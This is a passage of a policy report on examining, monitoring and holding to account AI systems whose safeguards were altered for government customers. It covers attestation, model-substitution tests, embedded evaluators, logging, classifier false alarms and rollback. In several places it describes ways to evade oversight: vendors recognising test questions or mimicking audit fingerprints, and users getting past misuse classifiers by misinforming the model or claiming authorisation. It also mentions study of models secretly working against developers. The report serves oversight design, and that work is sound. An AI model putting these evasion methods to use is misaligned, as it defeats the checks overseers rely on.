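Most tests do not need the customer's real data. The customer can write synthetic material, such as shipping records with the layout, abbreviations and typing errors of real ones, and the examiner can add harmful requests that the customer has not seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments where auditors can simulate realistic traffic and the audited company cannot watch or influence the tests.

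Synthetic material shows how the system responds, but not what people have asked it to do. To find misuse, the examiner has to read some real logs. The examiner should choose the sample, because a customer could leave out the worst conversations. A cleared employee then masks the names, and the examiner reads the conversations on the customer's premises while software records every file the examiner opens. The customer keeps the key to the masked names in case a conversation suggests that somebody broke the law.

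A small sample protects privacy but can miss rare misuse. If one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including a case. An AI model could read all the logs and pass only the suspicious ones to a person, but METR and Redwood had mixed results when they gave much of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". People should therefore also read a random sample of the conversations that the model did not flag.

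### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

A dishonest vendor could show the examiner a cautious version and give the customer a looser one. The same mismatch can happen by accident if an engineer installs the wrong file or changes a setting after the examiner leaves.

A signed version record is the simplest protection. The examiner calculates digital fingerprints of the weights, the system instructions and the filter settings. Each fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The examiner and vendor sign the list of fingerprints with cryptographic keys, and an inspector can later recalculate them from the deployed files. The record has to cover the whole configuration. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would be the same for both. Matching fingerprints show only that the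 approved files are on the machine, which might be running something else.

Secure hardware can show which software is running, through a process called attestation. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The examiner compares this measurement with the one from the tested system.

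*Attestable Audits* proposes running the audit inside such hardware. The auditor can test the model without the vendor revealing it or the auditor exposing sensitive data, and users can verify that a model complies. This design suits systems with altered safety settings because the vendor, customer and examiner may each have secrets to keep from the others.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, a practical attack on trusted execution environments, so the sealed area can be breached. Experience with AI developers is also limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions trials of mutually protected evaluations by Anthropic and AISI on secure Nvidia processors, but only with small systems that were not in production. An attestation also applies only to the software inside the sealed area, so a valid attestation for the model does not cover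 filters that run on another server.

An examiner who cannot inspect a system directly can judge it only by its answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, mainly to help customers who suspect that a seller has replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains how a seller can avoid detection by mixing answers from two models, or by recognising test questions and treating them differently. A vendor could use the second method to send an examiner's questions to the more cautious version of its system.

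*API-TAIL* (2026) reports one such test in detail. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A useful test must not raise an alarm over these differences, so this one looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature.

The researchers collected 143,955 answers, including some from 26 honest services that ran one of two openly available models. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An examiner who ran the test every month on an honest service would have up to a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the monthly results were independent. An alarm is therefore a useful warning but weak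 proof, and it should lead to an inspection of the machine before anyone accuses the vendor.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a system that builds fingerprints from the text a model returns and calculates how many questions an audit needs. It can also estimate the share of traffic a substitute model handles, if the examiner has already enrolled that substitute for comparison. But the paper cites research in which a weaker model learned through fine-tuning to imitate the fingerprint auditors were looking for.

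These tests are designed to detect a different model, but an altered system may be the same model with a slightly looser filter. Most of its answers would be indistinguishable from the approved version's. The examiner should therefore add questions about the subject of the alteration. If the approved filter blocks descriptions of explosives above a certain severity, questions just above and below that threshold could reveal a change that ordinary conversation would not. The examiner also needs a trusted copy of the approved version for comparison.

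### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read internal records and question the engineers who wrote them, which is difficult for someone who only tests a finished product.

On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as the first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's", though Anthropic said many details were still undecided.

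OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this project has six people and four months. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

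None of these assignments appears to include a version made for a particular customer. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limits the initial assessments to "models during training and internal use", which excludes the Department of War's use of a model. Anthropic describes a broader role, in which evaluators can follow decisions about how models are "built and deployed" and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That could cover Claude Gov and the exceptions for governments, but Anthropic does not appear to have said that it does.

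Some of the findings could still matter to these customers. If Apollo found that OpenAI's training had encouraged deception in a model, every version built on that model would be suspect. A reassuring result would be less useful, because it might no longer hold once the model was retrained for one customer.

Both companies could easily expand what the evaluators examine. An evaluator inside the company could compare an altered model with the base system before delivery, without seeing any of the customer's data. The evaluator might not need a security clearance unless the model or its training material was classified.

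OpenAI's evaluators would need more freedom to do this well. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An engineer who loosened a filter for one customer may be the only person who can explain the change, and a list made for a study of training could easily leave that engineer out.

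Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an evaluator should give staff a confidential way to make contact, and the company should put in writing what staff may say.

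### Who selects, pays and dismisses the examiner

An examiner of an altered system has to be independent of both the vendor and the customer. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its work, although it told AFP that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture also receives OpenAI's less restricted cybersecurity models as one of its partners. It therefore has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with both laboratories, and perhaps to be comfortable with altered systems in general.

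More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and Reuters later put the number above 200. The letter proposes that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and AFP reports that it may work at Anthropic with its own funds. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the necessary skills, so an examiner with no connections may be hard to find, and it is more realistic to demand full disclosure of those connections.

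*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and from Level 3 upwards it requires payment from a source other than the company being audited. When the altered system is for a government, the agency using it should not pay the auditor either. A small charge on every contract for such a system could go into a fund controlled by an outside body, which could also choose the examiner.

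How an examiner can be dismissed matters as much as how the examiner is paid, because a vendor can end an examination by cutting off access and an agency can end it by withdrawing a clearance. The examiner should therefore have a fixed term, and a party that ends it early should have to give written reasons to the outside body, which can appoint a replacement.

The laboratories and their evaluators have argued most about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek the right to approve the full text.

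Apollo's terms are a reasonable model. As quoted by Mowshowitz, they let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

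Examiners who depend on being invited back face pressure even if they have a right to publish. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A right of access that does not depend on developers' goodwill would reduce this pressure.

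### An invented classified deployment

Suppose a military intelligence agency uses an altered model on 40 isolated servers to summarise intercepted messages. The vendor retrained the model to accept violent and classified material, but kept a filter that blocks requests to profile the country's own citizens. An inspector general leads the examination with two cleared testers from outside the agency. Congress funds their work separately from the agency's budget.

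The testers run invented messages through the altered system and the base system, then read 300 real conversations with the names masked. They find nothing wrong. They then check the attestation from every server. The measurements from 38 servers match the signed version record, but two servers are running an earlier version, which an engineer had kept as a spare and which has no filter to block the profiling of citizens. The testers read the complete logs of those two servers and find 14 requests for profiles of citizens, none with legal approval.

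| Subject | What the examiner sees | What the oversight committees in Congress see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The weights, instructions, filter settings and change record | Every altered layer, with the reason and the approver | Which layers the vendor changed, and the general purpose |
| Tests | All prompts, answers and scores | Scores by subject, with examples of failures | Whether each fixed constraint held, and whether refusals fell elsewhere |
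| Identity | The attestation from each server | Two of 40 servers ran an unapproved version, and how it happened | Some servers ran an unapproved version, and the date of the repair |
| Use | 300 masked conversations and the full logs of two servers | An account of the 14 requests, without the citizens' names | The agency profiled citizens without legal approval 14 times |
| Limits of the examination | Every request for access that the agency refused | The same list, with the agency's reasons | The number of refusals, and whether they weaken the conclusions |
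| Independence | The testers' contracts and declarations of interest | The same documents | Who chose and paid the testers, and their past work for the vendor or agency |

The agency asks the inspector general to leave the two servers out of the public summary because it has already repaired them. The inspector general refuses, since a foreign intelligence service could not exploit a fault that no longer exists. The summary does omit the total number of servers, because readers might infer from it how many messages the agency can process.

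## Monitoring the system in use and controlling later changes

An external examination covers a system only until the examiners leave. After that, the vendor and the customer have to notice misuse and unapproved changes themselves. They should agree what to log before the system goes into use, because they cannot recreate missing records later.

### What to log, and who reads it

For every request, the log should contain:

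- the prompt, the answer, the time and a code that stands for the user
- the fingerprint of the model, instructions and filter settings that produced the answer
- any tools or databases the model used
- the classifier's score and what the filter did about it

A separate log should list every change of settings, with the old and new values, who made the change and who approved it. It should also show each time somebody read the request log, and any period when logging stopped, so that reviewers can tell a gap in logging from a period with no requests.

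An administrator could still delete an awkward log entry. The software can make deletions detectable by storing a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. Because the administrator could rebuild the whole chain, the customer should also send the latest fingerprint every day to an office outside the unit that uses the system.

| Reader | What they can read |
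|---|---|
| The unit using the system | Its own conversations, which it cannot delete from the log |
| The customer's review team | Flagged conversations, with names masked until there is a reason to unmask them |
| The vendor | Scores, counts and fault reports, plus any text the customer releases |
| The external examiner | The settings log and a random sample of conversations |
| The inspector general | Everything |

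It would be sensible to keep both logs for two years, the period suggested for the contract. Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, which is long enough to investigate an attack in progress but not misuse that an employee reports 45 days after it happens.

Each alert needs an owner and a deadline. The filter should immediately block requests that involve a fixed constraint, and a person can decide afterwards whether the block was right. For other alerts, a reviewer should have one working day to close the alert with a written reason, ask for the legal authority behind the request, or suspend the account and escalate the case.

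Reporting misuse up the chain of command is risky if someone higher up ordered it. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official asked whether a one-star general could report abuse of OpenAI's systems "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". Reviewers should therefore be able to send an alert directly to the inspector general, and their managers should not be able to close it.

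A vendor also needs a safe way to ask about a use that worries it. In his March 2026 memorandum on Anthropic, Emil Michael wrote that the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, and he cited this as hostile behaviour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it. Other vendors may conclude that not asking is safer. The contract should name an officer who receives such questions and state that asking them is not a breach.

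### What the vendor can see and stop

| | Vendor's own cloud | Customer's cloud account | Isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and answers | The vendor can, unless it has agreed not to | The customer can, and perhaps the cloud provider | Only people on the site can |
| Blocking a request | The vendor's filter can, and the vendor can adjust it immediately | A filter can, but the customer or cloud provider may control it | The installed filter can, but the vendor cannot adjust it remotely |
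| Stopping the system | The vendor can cut off access | The customer or cloud provider can | Someone with physical access can |
| Noticing that a safeguard is off | The vendor can check its own settings | The vendor depends on exported logs or an attestation | The vendor may not know until the next inspection |

Somebody at the department or a cloud provider has to read the risk scores that Claude Gov records, because Anthropic cannot.

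Google's agreement appears to leave the company with even less information. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see queries or answers on isolated classified networks. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that more than 600 Google employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the deal, partly because the company would no longer be able to monitor how the department used its AI.

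The vendor can't monitor an isolated system, but the customer can still run a classifier on its own machines and have its own staff review the alerts. The vendor can help by supplying the classifier, training the reviewers and providing test requests that should trigger alerts. Somebody outside the unit has to check that the reviewers do the work, since no one at the vendor will notice if they stop.

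### Whether OpenAI can verify its red lines

OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines at the Department of War holds only if the company sees the relevant traffic, recognises a forbidden use and is free to act.

It is unclear how much traffic OpenAI sees. "Cloud-only" does not specify whose cloud it is, and the published terms do not mention whether OpenAI stores the department's prompts. A classifier can score a prompt without storing it, but OpenAI would need stored records to find out whether 500 innocent-looking requests belonged to one programme. A commenter on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem with Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI. The commenter argued that if the department bypassed the safeguards, zero data retention would prevent OpenAI from learning about it, and the department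 would not tell OpenAI's engineers on site. The comment is not evidence that the agreement requires zero data retention, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its retention rules.

Recognising a forbidden use is harder. Suppose an analyst uploads 300 location records and asks which phones spent the night at the same address. A classifier can detect from the prompt, the files, the earlier conversation and the answer that the request is about people's movements. But it cannot reliably determine whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a judge approved the search, whether other analysts are sending 10,000 similar requests, or what the agency will do with the answer.

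Amodei made a similar argument in his leaked memorandum, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop or whether its data comes from US citizens, so getting round its refusals can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won work his own company had lost, and he gave no measurements for his estimate that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real". But his argument about missing information is correct, and it applies to Anthropic's models too.

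The same problem affects the red line on autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post with anonymous contributors, argues that cloud-only hosting does not rule out such weapons, because an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites a source who told The Verge that much of the identification and tracking before a strike takes place in the cloud. A request to identify the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer for checking or directly to a missile.

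The Verge's source also argued that mass surveillance needs too much data to run anywhere except the cloud, so a cloud-only rule does little to prevent it. But running in the cloud gives OpenAI its best chance of detecting surveillance, because millions of similar requests about individuals would stand out in the traffic counts even if nobody read them. An agency could avoid detection by asking the model once to write a search program and then running the program on its own computers, since OpenAI would see only one ordinary coding request.

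OpenAI also relies on the involvement of its own security-cleared staff. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* accepts that engineers working with the Pentagon arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had. However, The Intercept points out that OpenAI has not explained how its experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. A national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI staff a meaningful role in sensitive work. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the qualified wording of the limits means the company's leaders will not have lied to employees if the Pentagon lawfully uses the model "without OpenAI leadership's knowledge".

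Even if OpenAI recognises a forbidden use, it may not be allowed to block it. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes but also gives OpenAI control of the safety stack. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asked which provision prevails when the safety stack blocks something lawful. The answer is not in the published text. Days after the agreement, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The technical mechanisms were to be dealt with during a three-month implementation period. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome.

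Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered the critics in a LinkedIn post quoted by Glover. She wrote that the department had told OpenAI to build the model however it wanted and refuse whatever it wanted, as long as it did not try to govern operations through usage policies. She added that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". She has a point, because a filter can stop a request as it arrives. But a filter's reliability can be measured, and OpenAI has not published such a measurement for this deployment.

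On the public evidence, OpenAI may be able to detect some breaches and show that its classifiers were running, but it cannot verify that nobody crossed a red line. Its claims would be more credible if it reported how many requests the classifiers checked, what share of deliberately planted violations they caught, and how many alerts a cleared person read.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose people send a system one million requests a day, which for the Department of War would be about one request for every three people. Ten of the requests are prohibited. The classifier catches 90% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

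true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99.9% of permitted requests. If each alert takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 84 staff hours a day, or 10 to 11 cleared reviewers working eight hours each. Covering all seven days with 40-hour weeks takes about 15 people, before allowing for leave or illness.

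Reviewers can also learn very little about the amount of misuse from the number of alerts, because they would have received about 1,000 even if nobody had sent a prohibited request. After several weeks of false alarms, they may start closing alerts without reading them properly.

A second-stage filter can reduce the load. For example, a larger model could read the whole conversation behind each alert and compare it with the user's approved work. Assume it passes on 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones.

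| Per day, unless stated | First classifier alone | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests that reach a reviewer | 9 of 10 | 8.1 of 10 on average |
| False alarms that reach a reviewer | About 1,000 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.9% | 14% |
| Review time | 84 hours | Just under 5 hours |
| Prohibited requests missed in a year | 365 | About 690 |

One person can now do the reviewing, but the number of missed requests has almost doubled. The second stage cannot recover requests that the first stage missed, and it may clear alerts about the most carefully disguised misuse. For example, a user who expects scrutiny can write that the request is part of an authorised exercise. If the larger model tends to accept such statements, it will clear the alert.

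A user who repeatedly sends prohibited requests may still escape detection, because wording that works once will probably work again. If the two stages together miss 19% of prohibited requests and each miss is independent, a user who sends five would escape detection only about once in 4,000 times, but reusing successful wording makes escape more likely. Reviewers should therefore also look for unusual patterns in each account.

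The customer needs to know how many requests the second stage wrongly dismisses. Reading 50 of the roughly 950 dismissed alerts every day would take about four hours and would find a wrongly dismissed request about once every three weeks. Planting test requests is quicker. If 80 out of 100 independent planted requests reach a reviewer, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. People who did not build the classifier should write the test requests.

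Reviewing false alarms is much easier in a small deployment. If the 40 analysts at the invented customs agency each sent 100 requests a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce four false alarms a day, which would take 20 minutes to review. Even a far more sensitive classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would require less than three and a half hours of review a day. A vendor should therefore set the threshold for each deployment instead of copying it from a public product with millions of users.

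### Privacy and the ability to detect misuse

Each false alarm leads a reviewer to read the work of someone who did nothing wrong. In the example, the second stage reduces these intrusions from about 1,000 a day to 50, which protects privacy and saves reviewers' time. Software still processes every conversation, and some customers will not let a vendor do that.

Customers also have good reasons to limit retention. A complete record of an intelligence agency's questions would show a foreign spy what the agency does not know. The documents its analysts upload may also contain personal details about people nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

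Strict limits on reading and storing conversations can make monitoring worthless. Reviewers who are not allowed to read any text cannot tell a false alarm from a crime. If the system deletes each conversation immediately, nobody can investigate a complaint or learn why the classifier missed something.

The customer can reduce the conflict by keeping the text on its own premises and encrypting it with a key split between its security office and the inspector general, so that neither can open the archive alone. The review team can have a separate key that opens only flagged conversations. To help the vendor improve the classifier, the customer can send it the requests the classifier missed, rewritten with invented names and places.

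Some customers may want fewer limits and no human review, even by their own inspectors. A vendor should not grant both, because the fixed constraint on logging requires that someone outside the unit be able to read the logs.

### Which changes require a new test

Michael's memorandum also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model cannot change on its own was unrebutted. So if the system starts answering differently, somebody has probably changed the model, the instructions, a filter, a tool or the data, or users have started asking for different things. A good settings log will record most of these events, so the customer can decide in advance which ones require a comparative test.

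| Event | What to test before use |
|---|---|
| New base model, or any retraining | Everything in the original comparative test |
| Changed filter | Harmful and harmless requests on both sides of the new threshold |
| New system instructions | Requests outside the approved work, including false claims of authority |
| New tool or database | Whole tasks that use it, on copies of the real data |
| New purpose or new group of users | Tasks from the new work, after a fresh approval |
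| New hosting or logging | Planted requests, to confirm that alerts still reach a reviewer |

The official who approved the original alteration, or that person's successor, should sign the results. Testers should compare each new version with the original base system as well as with the previous version, because small changes add up. If the agreed limit is a rise of 1 percentage point in harmful answers, five successive changes that add 0.8 points each would all pass a comparison with the previous version but add 4 points in total.

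The Department of War already has part of such a procedure for Claude. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* summarises a sworn declaration, filed by Anthropic, in which Thiyagu Ramasamy states that new models are tested before approval and that the customer retires the old model only after confirming that the new one performs as expected. The summary does not mention comparing what the two versions refuse, so a customer could be satisfied with a model that works faster and refuses less.

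### Changes nobody noticed

There appears to be no public case of a government's altered system running with a safeguard off while the responsible officials believed it was on. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because any proof would be in secret logs.

Anthropic's misconfigured cyber evaluations and OpenAI's faulty identity checks for Daybreak were similar mistakes. The refusals at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were the opposite problem, and Anthropic worked on a solution once it learned of them.

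Users complain when a setting is too strict but may be pleased when it is too loose, so the customer has to check for loose settings. Suppose the customer sends 20 new planted requests through the live system every night, and the filter normally blocks 95% of such requests. An alarm that sounds when five or more get through would go off by chance about once a year, if the results are independent. If somebody switched the filter off, the alarm would almost certainly sound the first night. This check could miss a slightly raised threshold for months, so the customer also needs the daily fingerprint of the settings.

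### Emergencies, incidents and rollback

The advance approvals proposed for the contract let a vendor restore a safeguard quickly. The customer may also need to loosen one quickly, for example when a filter blocks reports of an ongoing attack. A duty officer should be able to switch to a looser setting that testers have already examined. The change should lapse after 24 hours unless a senior official signs an extension. Reviewers should then read every request that the original filter would have blocked. Nobody should be able to use this procedure to install an untested model or remove a fixed constraint.

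If a fixed constraint fails, a safeguard turns out to be off, or somebody uses the system outside its approved purpose, the customer and the vendor should treat it as an incident. Whoever discovers it should notify the other party and the external examiner within 24 hours. The first notice can be short:

- what happened, and on which version
- when it started, or the earliest date it could have started
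- how many requests and users it may involve
- whether the system is still running, and who decided that

Automatic deletion of the relevant logs should stop at the same time. A fuller report within 30 days should give the cause and the results of a new test. The vendor must also check whether other customers have the same fault and warn any that do, without naming the first customer.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier approved version. The customer should store that version's weights, instructions, filters and tool settings together, because nobody has tested the old weights with new instructions. The vendor and the customer should also practise rolling back, especially on isolated machines, where a technician may have to visit every server. A stored version can become a hazard, as the engineer's spare copy did in the invented military case, so the customer should encrypt each copy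 and require two people to activate it.

Sometimes the earlier version has the same fault or a worse one. The customer then has to choose between suspending the system and restricting it to tasks the fault does not affect. The customer should decide before delivery which work can stop and how staff would do the rest without the system.

Permissions should expire automatically. The software can warn the customer 30 days before the expiry date and restore the base settings on that date. Armed forces may object that a system could change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. A senior official could therefore postpone the expiry once, for up to 14 days, and send the reasons to the inspector general. On isolated machines, the installed configuration has to include the expiry date because the vendor cannot enforce it remotely.

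## Holding vendors and customers to account

When an altered system fails, somebody should be able to make the people responsible explain the failure, correct it and pay for the harm. Different institutions hold these powers. An inspector general can demand an explanation but cannot award damages, while a court can award them but may take years.

### Dividing the responsibility

Five parties can contribute to a failure, and each should be able to account for its own part:

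- Developer: how it changed the model, what its tests found and which weaknesses it knew about.
- Integrator, the company that builds the model into the customer's application: the instructions, tools and filters it added or removed.
- Approving official: why the customer needed the change, and which test results the official had read.
- Operator, the unit that uses the system: what its staff asked for and how they used the answers.
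- External examiner: what the examination covered and what the examiner could not see.

One organisation may have several of these roles. OpenAI developed the model it supplies to the Department of War and says it also runs the safety stack, while the department approves the uses and operates the system.

When the whole system fails, each party may still be able to show that its own part worked. The official who approves the system should be accountable for all of it, because they can refuse to put it into use until everyone else has supplied their results.

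### An invented failure

Suppose a US border agency uses an altered model to summarise travellers' messages. The original model refuses requests to assess whether a named person is planning a crime, so the agency has the developer retrain it to make these assessments. The developer follows the agency's written specification and warns that it has tested the altered model only in English.

The integrator later deletes an instruction that made the system quote the message behind each claim, because the quotations slowed the system down, and tells nobody about the change. The approving official then extends the system to Portuguese without a new test. An analyst asks about a traveller who ordered fireworks for a wedding, and the system answers that he is buying explosives. The analyst does not open the original message. Officers hold the man for 19 days, and he loses his job.

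| Party | Explain | Correct | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if the contract gives the agency access to its test records | Retrain the model and warn other customers | Probably not, because it met the specification and disclosed the limit |
| Integrator | Yes, from the settings log | Restore the instruction | Probably, at least to the agency, because nobody approved the deletion |
| Approving official | Yes, to the inspector general | Withdraw the approval for Portuguese | Almost certainly not in person, though the official could lose the job |
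| Agency, as operator | Yes, to the inspector general, and to a court if the man sues | Suspend the system and recheck other travellers | Possibly, to the man |
| Examiner | Yes, from the examination report | Correct the report if it overstated what the tests covered | Probably not, because the system changed after the examination |

The developer's liability depends on the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a military helicopter, and lower courts disagree about how far the defence extends to civilian purchases. If the developer had known that the model misread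 Portuguese and had not warned the government, the defence would fail.

A precise change record could save a developer a great deal of money, so developers have good reason to insist on one. Without it, the agency may also struggle to prove that the vendor broke the contract. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes purchases where this could happen. In some cases, companies introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirements for them.

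The man would have to sue the United States rather than the analyst. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for wrongful detention by law enforcement officers, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government might argue that approving the system was such a decision. If soldiers had detained him abroad during a war, he would probably get nothing, because the Act also excludes combat activities and claims that arise in foreign countries.

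### Testing duties in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets American defence policy. The fiscal year 2026 version includes several duties to assess AI, but Congress wrote none of them specifically for altered systems.

Section 1533 requires the Department of War to set up a team to assess AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the team must write a standard assessment framework by June 2027 and that the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A vendor could replace an altered model several times before then.

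A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The definition also excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. An altered model for 40 analysts would fall below the threshold if the department counted it as a separate system. If the department counted all versions of the model together, the analysts' version would belong to a major system, but the assessors might test only the most widely used version. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and they recommend that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

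Section 1512 is broader, requiring a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI systems the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must cover jailbreaks, which trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. This requirement should help protect an altered system from intruders, but it does not clearly apply when the department itself asks the vendor to remove a safeguard.

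The intelligence agencies have their own rules. Section 6602 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires each agency head to track and evaluate the performance of AI the agency buys or builds, including its safety and lawfulness. This covers altered models bought from vendors, but WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the section gives little guidance on how to do the evaluations. So an agency could test how well its model summarises documents and never compare the model's refusals with those of the base system.

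Section 6602 also directs agencies to promote sharing custom code and model weights for commonly used systems. This raises the same problem as sharing under NSPM-11, because the section does not expressly require a new approval for each recipient.

Section 6603 extends the intelligence community's AI policies to models that are "generally available to the public" and hosted in classified environments. Claude Gov and similar models are not available to the public, so this extension does not clearly cover them, although the general policies may. The section also requires standards for testing AI models in proportion to their risk. WilmerHale and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describe these standards as applying to publicly available models, but the paragraph that creates them has no such limit, so agencies should read it as covering altered models too.

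The same section states that it does not authorise intelligence officials to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This would not stop an official from asking for fewer refusals, because that changes what the model will do rather than the opinions it expresses.

Two other parts of the Act would be better models for a law on altered systems. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, with the reason and expected duration. Section 6522 requires the FBI to notify Congress of material changes to its terrorist watchlist policies within 30 days of their taking effect. With a similar requirement for safety settings, Congress would learn of alterations without having to approve them beforehand.

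### What GAO found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a study of the department's responsible-AI programme. Its six tenets cover matters such as governance, testing and monitoring. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, each about one AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance.

Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The division that helps staff apply the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

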